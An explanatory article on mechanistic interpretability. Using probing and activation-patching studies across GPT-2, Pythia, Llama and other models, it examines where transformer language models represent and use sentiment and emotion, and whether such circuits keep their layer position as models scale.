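# Where sentiment and other concept circuits sit in transformer language models, and whether they move as models grow

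## Transformer layers, circuits and the two claims at issue

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output by working out what its internal parts compute. Most of the work now concerns large language models. Nearly all of these are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers have long asked where in the stack a model handles a given concept, and they have often used sentiment, the positive or negative feeling in a text, to study this.

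The first claim at issue, the boundary claim, is that sentiment is processed in the layers nearest the input and the output. The second, the scaling claim, is that a larger model keeps the mechanisms of a smaller one. Each claim can be read in several ways, and telling the readings apart requires looking at how a transformer works.

### One sentence through a transformer

The GPT models and most chat systems are decoder-only transformers. The only task of such a model is to take a stretch of text, such as "This movie was not great", and assign a score to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard structure of these models, which the account below follows.

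Suppose the sentence splits into five tokens, one for each word. The embedding is a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each of the five tokens. Some models also add information about position here, but the row for "great" is the same in every sentence, so it can reflect only lexical sentiment, the feeling the word carries by itself. The layers have to produce the contextual sentiment, which takes the "not" into account.

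Each of the five positions now has its own vector, which researchers call the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer updates it in two steps.

An attention block comes first, made up of several attention heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions (after a linear transformation), and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, and they only move it forwards. Information can therefore move from "not" to "great" but not back, so the contextual sentiment of the phrase can appear only at "great" or later.

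The second step is an MLP (or feed-forward) block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the stream's size. Because of the non-linear function, the block's response to a negated positive word can differ from the sum of its responses to the word and to the negation.

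Write $x_{l-1}$ for the stream at one position before layer $l$, and $X_{l-1}$ for the streams at that position and all earlier ones. The update rule is then

$$m_l = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(X_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = m_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(m_l).$$

After the last layer, another large matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The scores for the next token come only from the final vector at the last position.

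The next token after "great" may well be a full stop, which reveals little about sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, avoided this problem by adding the words "Review Sentiment:" after each review and comparing the logits for "Positive" and "Negative". The logit for one answer minus the logit for its opposite is called the logit difference, the usual measure in this literature. With this prompt, attention heads also have to move information about the sentiment of "not great" from the review to the final colon.

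### Why early information stays readable

Each layer adds to the stream and replaces nothing. Applying the update rule over all $L$ layers gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ \mathrm{Attn}_l(X_{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(m_l) \right],$$

so the final vector is the embedding plus the output of every component on the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. What one layer has written stays there until another layer writes something that cancels it.

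For example, let $d$ be a unit vector that points towards positive sentiment, so $d \cdot x_l$ measures how positive the stream is after layer $l$. Suppose that in a 12-layer model, an MLP block in layer 1 adds 3 units along $d$ at the position of "great", and nothing else writes along $d$ until layer 8, where a head that has drawn on "not" adds −5. Any component that reads along $d$ in layers 2 to 7 gets +3, although none of those layers computed it. From layer 9 onwards, the reading is −2. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues observed a flip of this kind at negated words in GPT-2 small.

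The example also explains much of why concept circuits are hard to locate. A probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept from the internal vectors) could find the sentiment of "great" in all of layers 1 to 7, so its success at layer 7 would not show that layer 7 has any special role.

What a layer writes to the stream does not always remain fully available to later layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what they read. Most models also rescale the vector before each block reads it, a step called layer normalisation. If the vector has grown longer since an early layer wrote to it, that layer's contribution makes up a smaller share of what a late component receives. Each component also receives only the sum of all earlier contributions. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the output of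 layer 3 is still part of the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot pick it out.

Some recent designs change the rule for this reason. In Attention Residuals, a scheme from the Kimi team, each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that the weights come from a softmax over depth, with a learned query vector for each layer, whereas the ordinary stream weights all earlier layers equally. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with a variant that uses fewer resources. It sums the outputs within groups of four transformer blocks and applies the weights to those sums. In such a model, an early output can get almost no weight at one layer and a large weight at the next, so the simple argument for persistence no longer holds. GPT-2, Pythia (a family of open models built for research) and the other open models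 in most sentiment experiments use the plain sum.

### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this text is positive" or "this word is a name". The term has no settled formal definition, as the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adopts a common working definition, in which features are directions in the space of internal vectors, each corresponding to an interpretable concept.

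A direction is a line through that space, like $d$ above. The linear representation hypothesis is that models store concepts as directions, where a combination of concepts corresponds to the sum of their vectors and the strength of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models store some concepts this way, from a strong version, in which they store all concepts this way. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version in some models. Sentiment can be stored as a direction even if only the weak version is true, and Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a single direction captures most of it in the models they studied.

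However, a direction rarely isolates one feature. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and by the middle of a 50-layer model the earlier layers together have about a hundred times as many. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. A measurement along the sentiment direction may therefore include traces of other features.

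A circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define it as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on one task. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the connections between them. Faithfulness can be tested with a form of activation patching, which swaps values between runs. For the example sentence, one could run the model on "This movie was not great" while feeding every connection outside the proposed circuit with values from a run on "This movie was really great". If the model still classifies the sentence as negative, the circuit is faithful. In practice, researchers accept circuits that are only approximately faithful, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full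 model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because the network may contain a second route to the same answer that the search missed. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues note that no definitive check for completeness exists. Heads and layers may also be the wrong units of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues point to heads that serve several unrelated functions and to representations that may span several layers. A claim such as "negation happens in layer 9" is therefore a convenient approximation, even when the experiment behind it is sound.

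### Sentiment as a test case

Sentiment suits this kind of work because labelled examples are plentiful and easy to get. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for instance, has 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, with human ratings for every phrase inside them. Pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment are also easy to write. "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible" have the same length and differ in one word, as patching experiments require. Even very small models can complete a simple review with a suitable adjective, so researchers can study them without further training.

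Single words can also carry sentiment, but context can change it. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, contrasts "great movie" with "oh great, it's raining". A word list would handle the first, but the second requires understanding the situation. Researchers can therefore ask whether a model handles shallow sentiment, which is carried by single words, and deep sentiment, which depends on context, in different places.

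Research on how language models represent sentiment predates transformers. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network trained to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without any sentiment labels. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value also pushed the text that the network generated towards that sentiment, although some "negative" reviews still contained favourable sentences. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a recurrent design that reads text step by step and carries a single state forward. It had only one layer, so the study could not show at what depth sentiment sits in a multi-layer network.

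### The boundary claim

The weak form of the boundary claim is that some sentiment processing happens in the layers next to the embedding or the unembedding. The strong form is that nearly all of it happens there, and that the layers in between do little more than pass the result along.

The weak form is hard to deny. "Great" and "terrible" enter the network as different vectors, and the output scores for "Positive" and "Negative" have to differ. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) reports that concepts with strong lexical cues sometimes show a distinctive structure after the first one or two layers. But the embedding and unembedding could not process sentiment on their own. Elhage and colleagues showed that the direct path between them, which skips every layer, can only capture which token tends to follow which. A model with only that path could react to "great" but could not take into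 account the "not" in "not great".

Hatua's study of GPT-2 is the closest published result to the strong form, which is the version worth arguing about. It placed the detection of sentiment words in layers 0 to 3 and most of the handling of context in layers 8 to 11. Together these ranges cover eight of the model's twelve layers, so they are the two ends of the network only in a loose sense. Anyone who defends the strong form has to say how many layers count as an end, because "the first and last layer" is a much bolder claim than "the first and last third".

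Other measurements fit it less well. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), probes for emotion were most accurate halfway through one model and three quarters of the way through another. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolves negation in its middle-to-late layers. Because a concept can persist through later layers once the model has computed it, these measurements show where the concept stands out most clearly, which may not be where the model computes it.

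### The scaling claim

The scaling claim has three versions, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The strictest version is that a larger model uses the same components. This makes sense only if "same" means "of the same kind", for instance a head that copies names in both models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 need not have the same function in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data.

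A looser version of the claim is that the larger model runs the same algorithm, possibly on different heads and more of them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found evidence for this in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models' circuits grew with model size, while the steps stayed similar. The four tasks studied included choosing the right name and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, but none involved sentiment.

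The last version is that a circuit keeps its relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, so that something in layer 6 of a 12-layer model should appear near layer 16 of a 32-layer model. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, shows that whether a circuit appears to move can depend on whether its position is given as a layer number or a relative depth. For a name-choosing task, the most important head in three Pythia models of increasing size was in layers 8, 12 and 16. The models have 12, 24 and 32 layers, so the relative depths are 0.67, 0.5 and 0.5. In the Qwen2.5 family, the top head went from layer 23 of 24 in the smallest model to layer 0 in the two larger ones. Venkatesh scored each head on only 20 sentences, so the exact positions are somewhat uncertain. The measurement convention can also matter as much as the model. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026),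 an apparent drift in depth across the Pythia sizes reversed when the convention changed.

If the scaling claim holds, researchers can study the internals of a model with a hundred million parameters and expect the results to apply to models too large or too closed to examine directly. The boundary claim matters for choosing which layers a safety monitor should read. Developers already have to make this choice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for example, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained their probes for cyber misuse on a single layer from the middle of the model.

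## Where sentiment can be read: probes across the layers

Most published claims about which layers represent sentiment come from probes, which take little compute because they read the model's internal vectors without altering them. The results vary widely. Three studies of the same 28-layer, 3-billion-parameter Llama model put the best layer for sentiment or emotion anywhere from layer 1 to layer 14. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers built their probes.

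### How a linear probe works

A researcher starts with labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, runs each one through the model with the weights fixed, and saves the residual stream after layer $l$. This gives one vector per token, but the probe takes only one per text. Researchers therefore combine or select vectors, a step called pooling, usually by averaging them all or keeping the last token's.

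Call the pooled vector $h_l$. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of its entries, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(w_l \cdot h_l + b_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training changes only the weights $w_l$ and the constant $b_l$. For more than two classes, such as a list of emotions, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses the equivalent form $\mathrm{softmax}(A h_l + b)$, where $A$ has one row of weights per class. The layer's score is the probe's accuracy on texts kept out of training. The researcher then trains a fresh probe for every other layer and plots accuracy against depth.

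The weight vector $w_l$ is a direction in the residual stream, so each linear probe also gives a candidate sentiment direction for its layer, and these directions can differ between layers. Some researchers prefer a non-linear probe, usually a small MLP. It can detect patterns that no single direction captures, but more of its accuracy can come from the probe's own computation rather than from the model's representation.

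### Presence, ease of extraction and use

If a probe at layer 12 labels 90% of reviews correctly, this could mean that information about sentiment is present at that layer, that it is easy to extract there, or that the model uses it there.

The claim that sentiment information is present at a layer is the weakest of these claims. The token embeddings of a review already contain everything the model needs to work out the review's sentiment. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that have lost no information. Given all the token vectors at layer 0, such a probe could succeed by doing the later layers' computation itself.

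The layer at which a concept becomes readable depends on the method used to read it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared an MLP probe with the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate layer. On a sequence task in a 26-layer model, the MLP probe reached 91% accuracy at layer 5, while the logit lens scored zero up to layer 15 and reached 60% at layer 20. A trained linear probe is more flexible than the logit lens, so the gap between it and the MLP probe would probably be smaller.

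A model uses the sentiment information in a layer only if a later component reads that information and the output would change without it. Probe accuracy alone cannot show this, because a probe has no effect on the model's computation.

### Checks on what a probe has learned

A probe may score well because it has memorised words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Such labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words. The probe's selectivity is then

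$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested this with part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy and selectivity also favoured different layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can recognise individual words more easily in the first layer. A sentiment probe on an early layer could gain accuracy in the same way, by memorising that "great" is positive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe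 has relied on spurious features.

Many sentiment studies use a simpler but weaker control, shuffling the labels among the texts. Shuffling removes any pattern that would carry over to new texts, so even a probe that relies entirely on vocabulary scores at chance. The control can expose faults such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it cannot distinguish contextual sentiment from lexical sentiment.

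A word-count baseline is better suited to that. The researcher trains a second classifier using only the word counts of each text. The common TF-IDF version gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. The difference between the probe's score and the second classifier's score shows how much the model's vectors add to the word counts.

None of these checks tests whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information and observing the effect on the model. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. The model then completed its prediction from the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number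 of random directions.

For a single direction with unit vector $\hat{w}$, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting one direction does not test whether a model needs the information. Elazar and colleagues, for example, needed 18 rounds of deletion before a linear classifier could no longer detect where phrases begin.

The study used BERT, a 12-layer transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label. Deleting this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions of the same size lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no significant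 correlation with the damage from deletion. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase result shows that a model can carry readable information it does not need for its output.

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could read coarse part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer of BERT, but deleting that information did by far the most damage at layer 11. When they hid the target word from the model, deletion did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the information accurately only towards the end of the network. The method deletes only what a linear classifier can detect, and it may delete correlated properties too. The study did not cover sentiment.

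### Depth profiles for emotion and sentiment

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* used about 400,000 Reddit-style texts in seven classes (six emotions and neutral). Its probes were two-layer MLPs that read the last token at five depths. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, accuracy was 14.4% (chance level) at the embedding, 73.6% a quarter of the way through, 77.6% halfway, 77.0% at three quarters and 76.7% at the end. In Qwen3-4B, the corresponding figures were 14.3%, 63.6%, 72.1%, 79.8% and 78.8%. Five measurements are too few to locate either peak precisely, and LLaMA's accuracy is nearly flat from the middle onwards. Qwen3-32B labelled the texts and wrote some of them, so the scores measure agreement with that model's labels rather than with human judgement.

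Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, studied the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model at every layer. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in each of 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions. They selected layer 11 by cross-validation within the training data, and a linear probe there reached 63.6% accuracy on held-out descriptions. Accuracy was similar across layers 8 to 17 and fell towards the output.

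A TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6% on the same test, and a probe on the averaged embeddings reached 54.5%. Chance is 10%, so word counts alone account for about five sixths of the probe's peak margin over chance in the middle layers. The first 11 layers add only nine points. In distinguishing "afraid" from "terrified", word counts did slightly better than the probe (61.4% against 60.3%).

On the embedding layer, one study's probe scores at chance and the other's scores 54.5%, because the studies pool tokens differently. The first uses only the last token, whose vector at layer 0 contains nothing about the earlier words. The second averages over all tokens, so its input contains a trace of every word. When a last-token probe starts at chance and then rises steeply, it therefore shows that attention has not yet brought emotional information to the last position at layer 0, not that the embedding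 lacks this information.

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested twelve types of classifier and six pooling methods on Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three sets of film reviews and a set of texts labelled with six emotions. They concluded that positive and negative sentiment is most readable in the middle layers and specific emotions in the early ones. Their results for individual settings support this less clearly. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the best score was 96.05% at layer 3, near the input, and the second best was 95.99% at layer 14, near the middle. The test set has 1,821 sentences, so the two scores differ by one sentence. On IMDB reviews, the classifier at layer 4 got about two more reviews right than the one at layer 16, out of 7,000.

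All three studies include the 28-layer Llama model, so their results can be compared directly. "Combined" pooling joins the average, maximum and minimum over all tokens into one long vector.

| Study | Labels | Pooling | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* | 7 classes, Reddit-style texts | Last token | 14 (five depths tested) | 77.6% |
| Bollepally and colleagues | 10 emotions, situations | Average | 11 | 63.6% |
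| Di Palma and colleagues | Positive or negative, reviews | Combined | 5 | 95.9% |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Positive or negative, reviews | Last token | 13 | 95.2% |
| Di Palma and colleagues | 6 emotions | Combined | 1 | 82.2% |
| Di Palma and colleagues | 6 emotions | Last token | 4 | 69.4% |

With the same sentences and the same model, the best layer moves from 5 to 13 when the probe uses the last token's vector instead of the combined vector. This is probably because a probe on the combined vector can detect sentiment at the words that carry it, whereas a last-token probe can detect it only after attention heads have moved it to the last token. The accuracies in different rows are not comparable, because the number of classes and the difficulty of the texts differ.

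Work on single words also suggests that results depend on method, but it shows some regularity too. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, including frequency, concreteness and valence, which is how positive or negative people find a word. Most of the properties came from human ratings and reaction times. Five of the models were decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, larger than those in most sentiment studies. The researchers presented each word alone, in a fixed question about its meaning, or in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the vectors across those sentences.

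To summarise a whole curve instead of its highest point, they computed a centre of mass:

$$\mathrm{COM} = \frac{\sum_{l} (l/L)\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l} \Delta_l},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\Delta_l$ is the selectivity at layer $l$ minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. With the averaged sentences, frequency and similar properties had their centre earlier than valence and concreteness. The order of the properties correlated above 0.3 between every pair of models, and the correlations rose above 0.7 among models of the same architecture. The last layer was never the best for any property in any model.

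Valence is most readable after the embedding layer, even though it is close to a definition of lexical sentiment and might be expected to peak at the embedding itself. This suggests that a model keeps refining its representation of a word's feeling after the embedding lookup. The effect is modest for words in context, which kept 80% to 90% of their peak selectivity through large parts of the network. Words on their own peaked later and more sharply. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that changing the extraction method can matter as much as changing the model.

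Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, got another answer by defining the key layer differently, as the layer with the largest one-step rise in the average probe score of positive examples. They had chosen sentiment as an example of an early-layer signal, but in Gemma-2-2B it consolidated in the later layers. Their score is the raw product $w \cdot x_l$, which also grows if the norm of the residual stream increases with depth. The largest rise could therefore occur in a later layer even if positive and negative texts were no easier to tell apart there.

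### What remains when the emotion words are gone

Because the word-count baseline is strong, emotion probes may be detecting only emotional vocabulary. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this with texts that convey an emotion without naming it. One conveys grief by describing a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photograph and a small urn.

Keeman compared two sets of texts. The first had 80 crowdsourced descriptions with explicit emotion words, ten for each of eight emotions. The second had 96 vignettes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. Each emotion appeared in three topic areas, so that a probe could not succeed on topic alone. Another 96 texts covered the same areas without emotional content. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each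 in its base and instruction-tuned versions. The probes read the position just before the model's answer.

The scores are AUROC values. For two classes, AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Probes for the eight emotions scored 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models when the emotion words were present. Without those words, they scored 0.933 and 0.954 in the two versions of the 1-billion model and between 0.981 and 0.989 in the larger models. Probes still distinguished emotional vignettes from neutral texts almost perfectly in every model. Their score on this task reached its ceiling between layers 3 and 6, or 9% to 38% of the way through, depending on the model.

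Keeman concludes that models have two separable mechanisms: an early one that detects that a text is emotional, and a later one that identifies the emotion and relies partly on keywords. Transfer tests between the two sets of texts are consistent with this reliance on keywords. Probes trained on the keyword texts scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, while probes trained on the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the keyword texts. The probes trained on keyword texts seem to rely on words the vignettes lack. When Keeman disabled one attention layer at a time in the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, only one layer was critical for the keyword texts, compared with 12 of 16 for the vignettes, which suggests that keywords offer a shortcut.

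The results rule out the possibility that emotion probes respond only to words such as "devastated" and "furious", but the probes may still use other lexical cues. "Urn", for example, is not an emotion word, but it occurs mostly in texts about death. Keeman checked the vignettes against fixed lists of about 20 to 25 terms per emotion and some 70 positive and negative words. A trained word-count classifier would be a harder test, because it can learn associations like that of "urn" with grief. The situations used by Bollepally and colleagues show how much a classifier can learn from such associations. One description labelled "angry" reads "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", which contains no emotion word, yet a word-count classifier still scored 54.6% over the whole set.

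Vividness is unlikely to explain the near-perfect separation of emotional from neutral text. The emotional vignettes were more vivid than the neutral ones, so Keeman wrote 24 detailed neutral passages on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe gave these passages an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, against 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. However, the new passages deliberately left out human stakes, relationships and danger, so a probe that detects people in difficult situations, rather than emotion, would pass the same test. One author wrote all the vignettes, and no panel of readers confirmed which emotions they convey. The two main sets also differ in origin and style, so the missing keywords may not be the only cause of the drop in score.

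The early ceiling is the most relevant finding for locating sentiment. It means the first few layers already combine information from several words. But the emotional class contains joy as well as grief, so the result concerns emotional significance, not the difference between positive and negative. The peaks for the keyword texts are little help in locating sentiment, because the scores were at their ceiling. Both versions of Llama-3-8B had a highest score of 1.000, one at layer 18 and the other at layer 32.

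### Why a peak does not locate a circuit

Many of the profiles above peak in the middle layers, but this does not locate the sentiment circuit there, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. A high score at layer 14 could come from layer 14 itself or from a single component in layer 2.

In the earlier 12-layer example, layer 1 marks "great" as positive and layer 8 reverses this because of "not". Suppose a head in layer 9 then copies the result to the last token, and a head in layer 11 uses it to raise the score for "Negative". The accuracy of a last-token probe would jump at layer 9, and would peak there if unrelated information made the classes harder to separate from layer 10 onwards. That peak would reflect only the copying step and would not reveal the steps in layers 1, 8 and 11.

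The steepest rise in probe accuracy is more informative than the peak, because a rise shows that something has made the concept easier to read at that position. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, most of the rise at the last token came in the first quarter of the network, well before the peak. But a rise cannot show whether any later component uses the new information. Testing that requires changing the internal vectors and measuring the effect on the output, as in activation patching.

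Recent interventions confirm that a probe can read information the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split an internal vector into many narrower features, to separate features that mattered only to a probe from those that also mattered to the model's output. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Removing the shared features flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Some of what a probe reads can therefore affect the model's output, but the probe's weights do not show which part.

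Palit and colleagues found a similar split for four concepts, including sentiment. Removing features that contributed only to the probe score lowered the score and mostly left the next token unchanged. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely affected the probe score. These results are weaker evidence about sentiment circuits than the figures suggest, because the next token in ordinary text need not express the concept. The model could still use the features that the probe reads when a prompt calls for "Positive" or "Negative" as the answer.

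Steering at a layer chosen by its probe score can also fail. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the researchers selected layer 9 because linear probes were close to their best there. They then tried to steer the model by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at a single layer. For happiness, the probes detected the change at that layer, but it faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Adding the direction over a range of layers made the effect last to the output.

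## Where sentiment is used: activation patching at the first and last layers

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the sentiment information that a probe can read, by changing an internal value and measuring the effect on the output. The result depends heavily on which value the researcher changes. One common form of patching has its maximum effect at the first and last layers of every model, whatever it has learned.

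### The procedure

The standard method compares two texts and takes three runs of the model, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out. For sentiment, the steps are:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one word, such as "This movie was great. Review Sentiment:" and the same text with "terrible". Call the first one clean and the second one corrupted.
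2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values. Record the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative".
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference again.
4. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but at one chosen place overwrite the value with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the altered value.
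5. Compare the three logit differences, then repeat step 4 for the next place.

The prompts need the same number of tokens, because a value saved at the fourth token has to go back in at the fourth token. Researchers usually report the result as a normalised effect:

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

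$E$ is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference. If the clean logit difference is +3 and the corrupted one is −3, a patch that brings the difference to 0 has an effect of 3/6, or 0.5. $E$ is negative when the patched component pushes the output away from the correct answer.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, reports that results are usually shown as a line plot of the output against the patched layer. Claims about where a concept sits are often based on the peak of such a plot.

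### How the prompts and the metric shape the result

Patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that register "political leader" or "the answer is a country", because those behave the same way in both runs. Patching between prompts that differ only in "great" and "terrible" therefore finds components that respond to lexical sentiment. Finding where a model handles negation requires a pair such as "not great" and "really great".

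Even within one task, the heads that patching finds depend on which words are changed. Zhang and Nanda asked GPT-2 small to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave a ticket to" with the right name, here "Anna". When they changed the second "Tom", patching missed most of the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three of these heads.

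Some studies corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of the key word. Zhang and Nanda tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and found a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when they swapped in another word. Across their settings for this task, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a word swap.

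Noise may disrupt more than the information under study because it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. In the name-choosing task, the copying heads normally gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). With word replacement, they attended as usual, but with the names' roles reversed. Noise does not always exaggerate the peak, however, since word replacement gave a sharper one for some arithmetic tasks in another model.

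The choice of metric can also move the peak. Suppose that "Positive" and "Negative" are the only possible answers, so the probability of "Positive" is $\sigma(\mathrm{LD})$. A patch that raises the logit difference from −3 to −1 raises this probability from 5% to 27%, while one that raises it from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. Both patches cover a third of the distance between −3 and +3, but the second has about twice the effect on the probability.

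Probability can also miss components that push against the correct answer, because it cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted prompt left the correct name with a probability of only 0.03. Probability then missed one of two heads known to suppress that name, while the logit difference detected both.

Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it can mislead in sentiment experiments because a patch that simply damages the model tends to bring the two answers' scores closer together. In the +3/−3 example, a patch that destroyed all information about sentiment would score 0.5 without restoring any positive sentiment. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately.

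The direction of patching also matters. Inserting clean values into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and inserting corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary. Suppose a model reads "This movie was great, I loved it" and answers "Positive" only if both sentiment words are positive. Restoring one word in the negative version doesn't change the answer, but corrupting one word in the positive version does. If either word is enough for "Positive", restoring one word changes the answer and corrupting one doesn't. Both versions of a sentiment pair are ordinary sentences, so researchers can easily patch in both directions.

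### What to replace

The coarsest target is the residual stream at one position after one layer. This replaces everything that the embedding and all earlier components have written there. A more precise option is to replace the output of one attention head or MLP block. If the component writes $c$, the stream after it becomes

$$x' = x^{\text{corr}} + (c^{\text{clean}} - c^{\text{corr}}),$$

so only one term of the sum changes.

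In both cases, every later component can respond to the change. Path patching restricts the change to one connection, so only one chosen component receives the clean value and the others receive the corrupted one. This can show whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head, but it requires many more runs. Ferrando and colleagues describe a gradient-based approximation that scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass.

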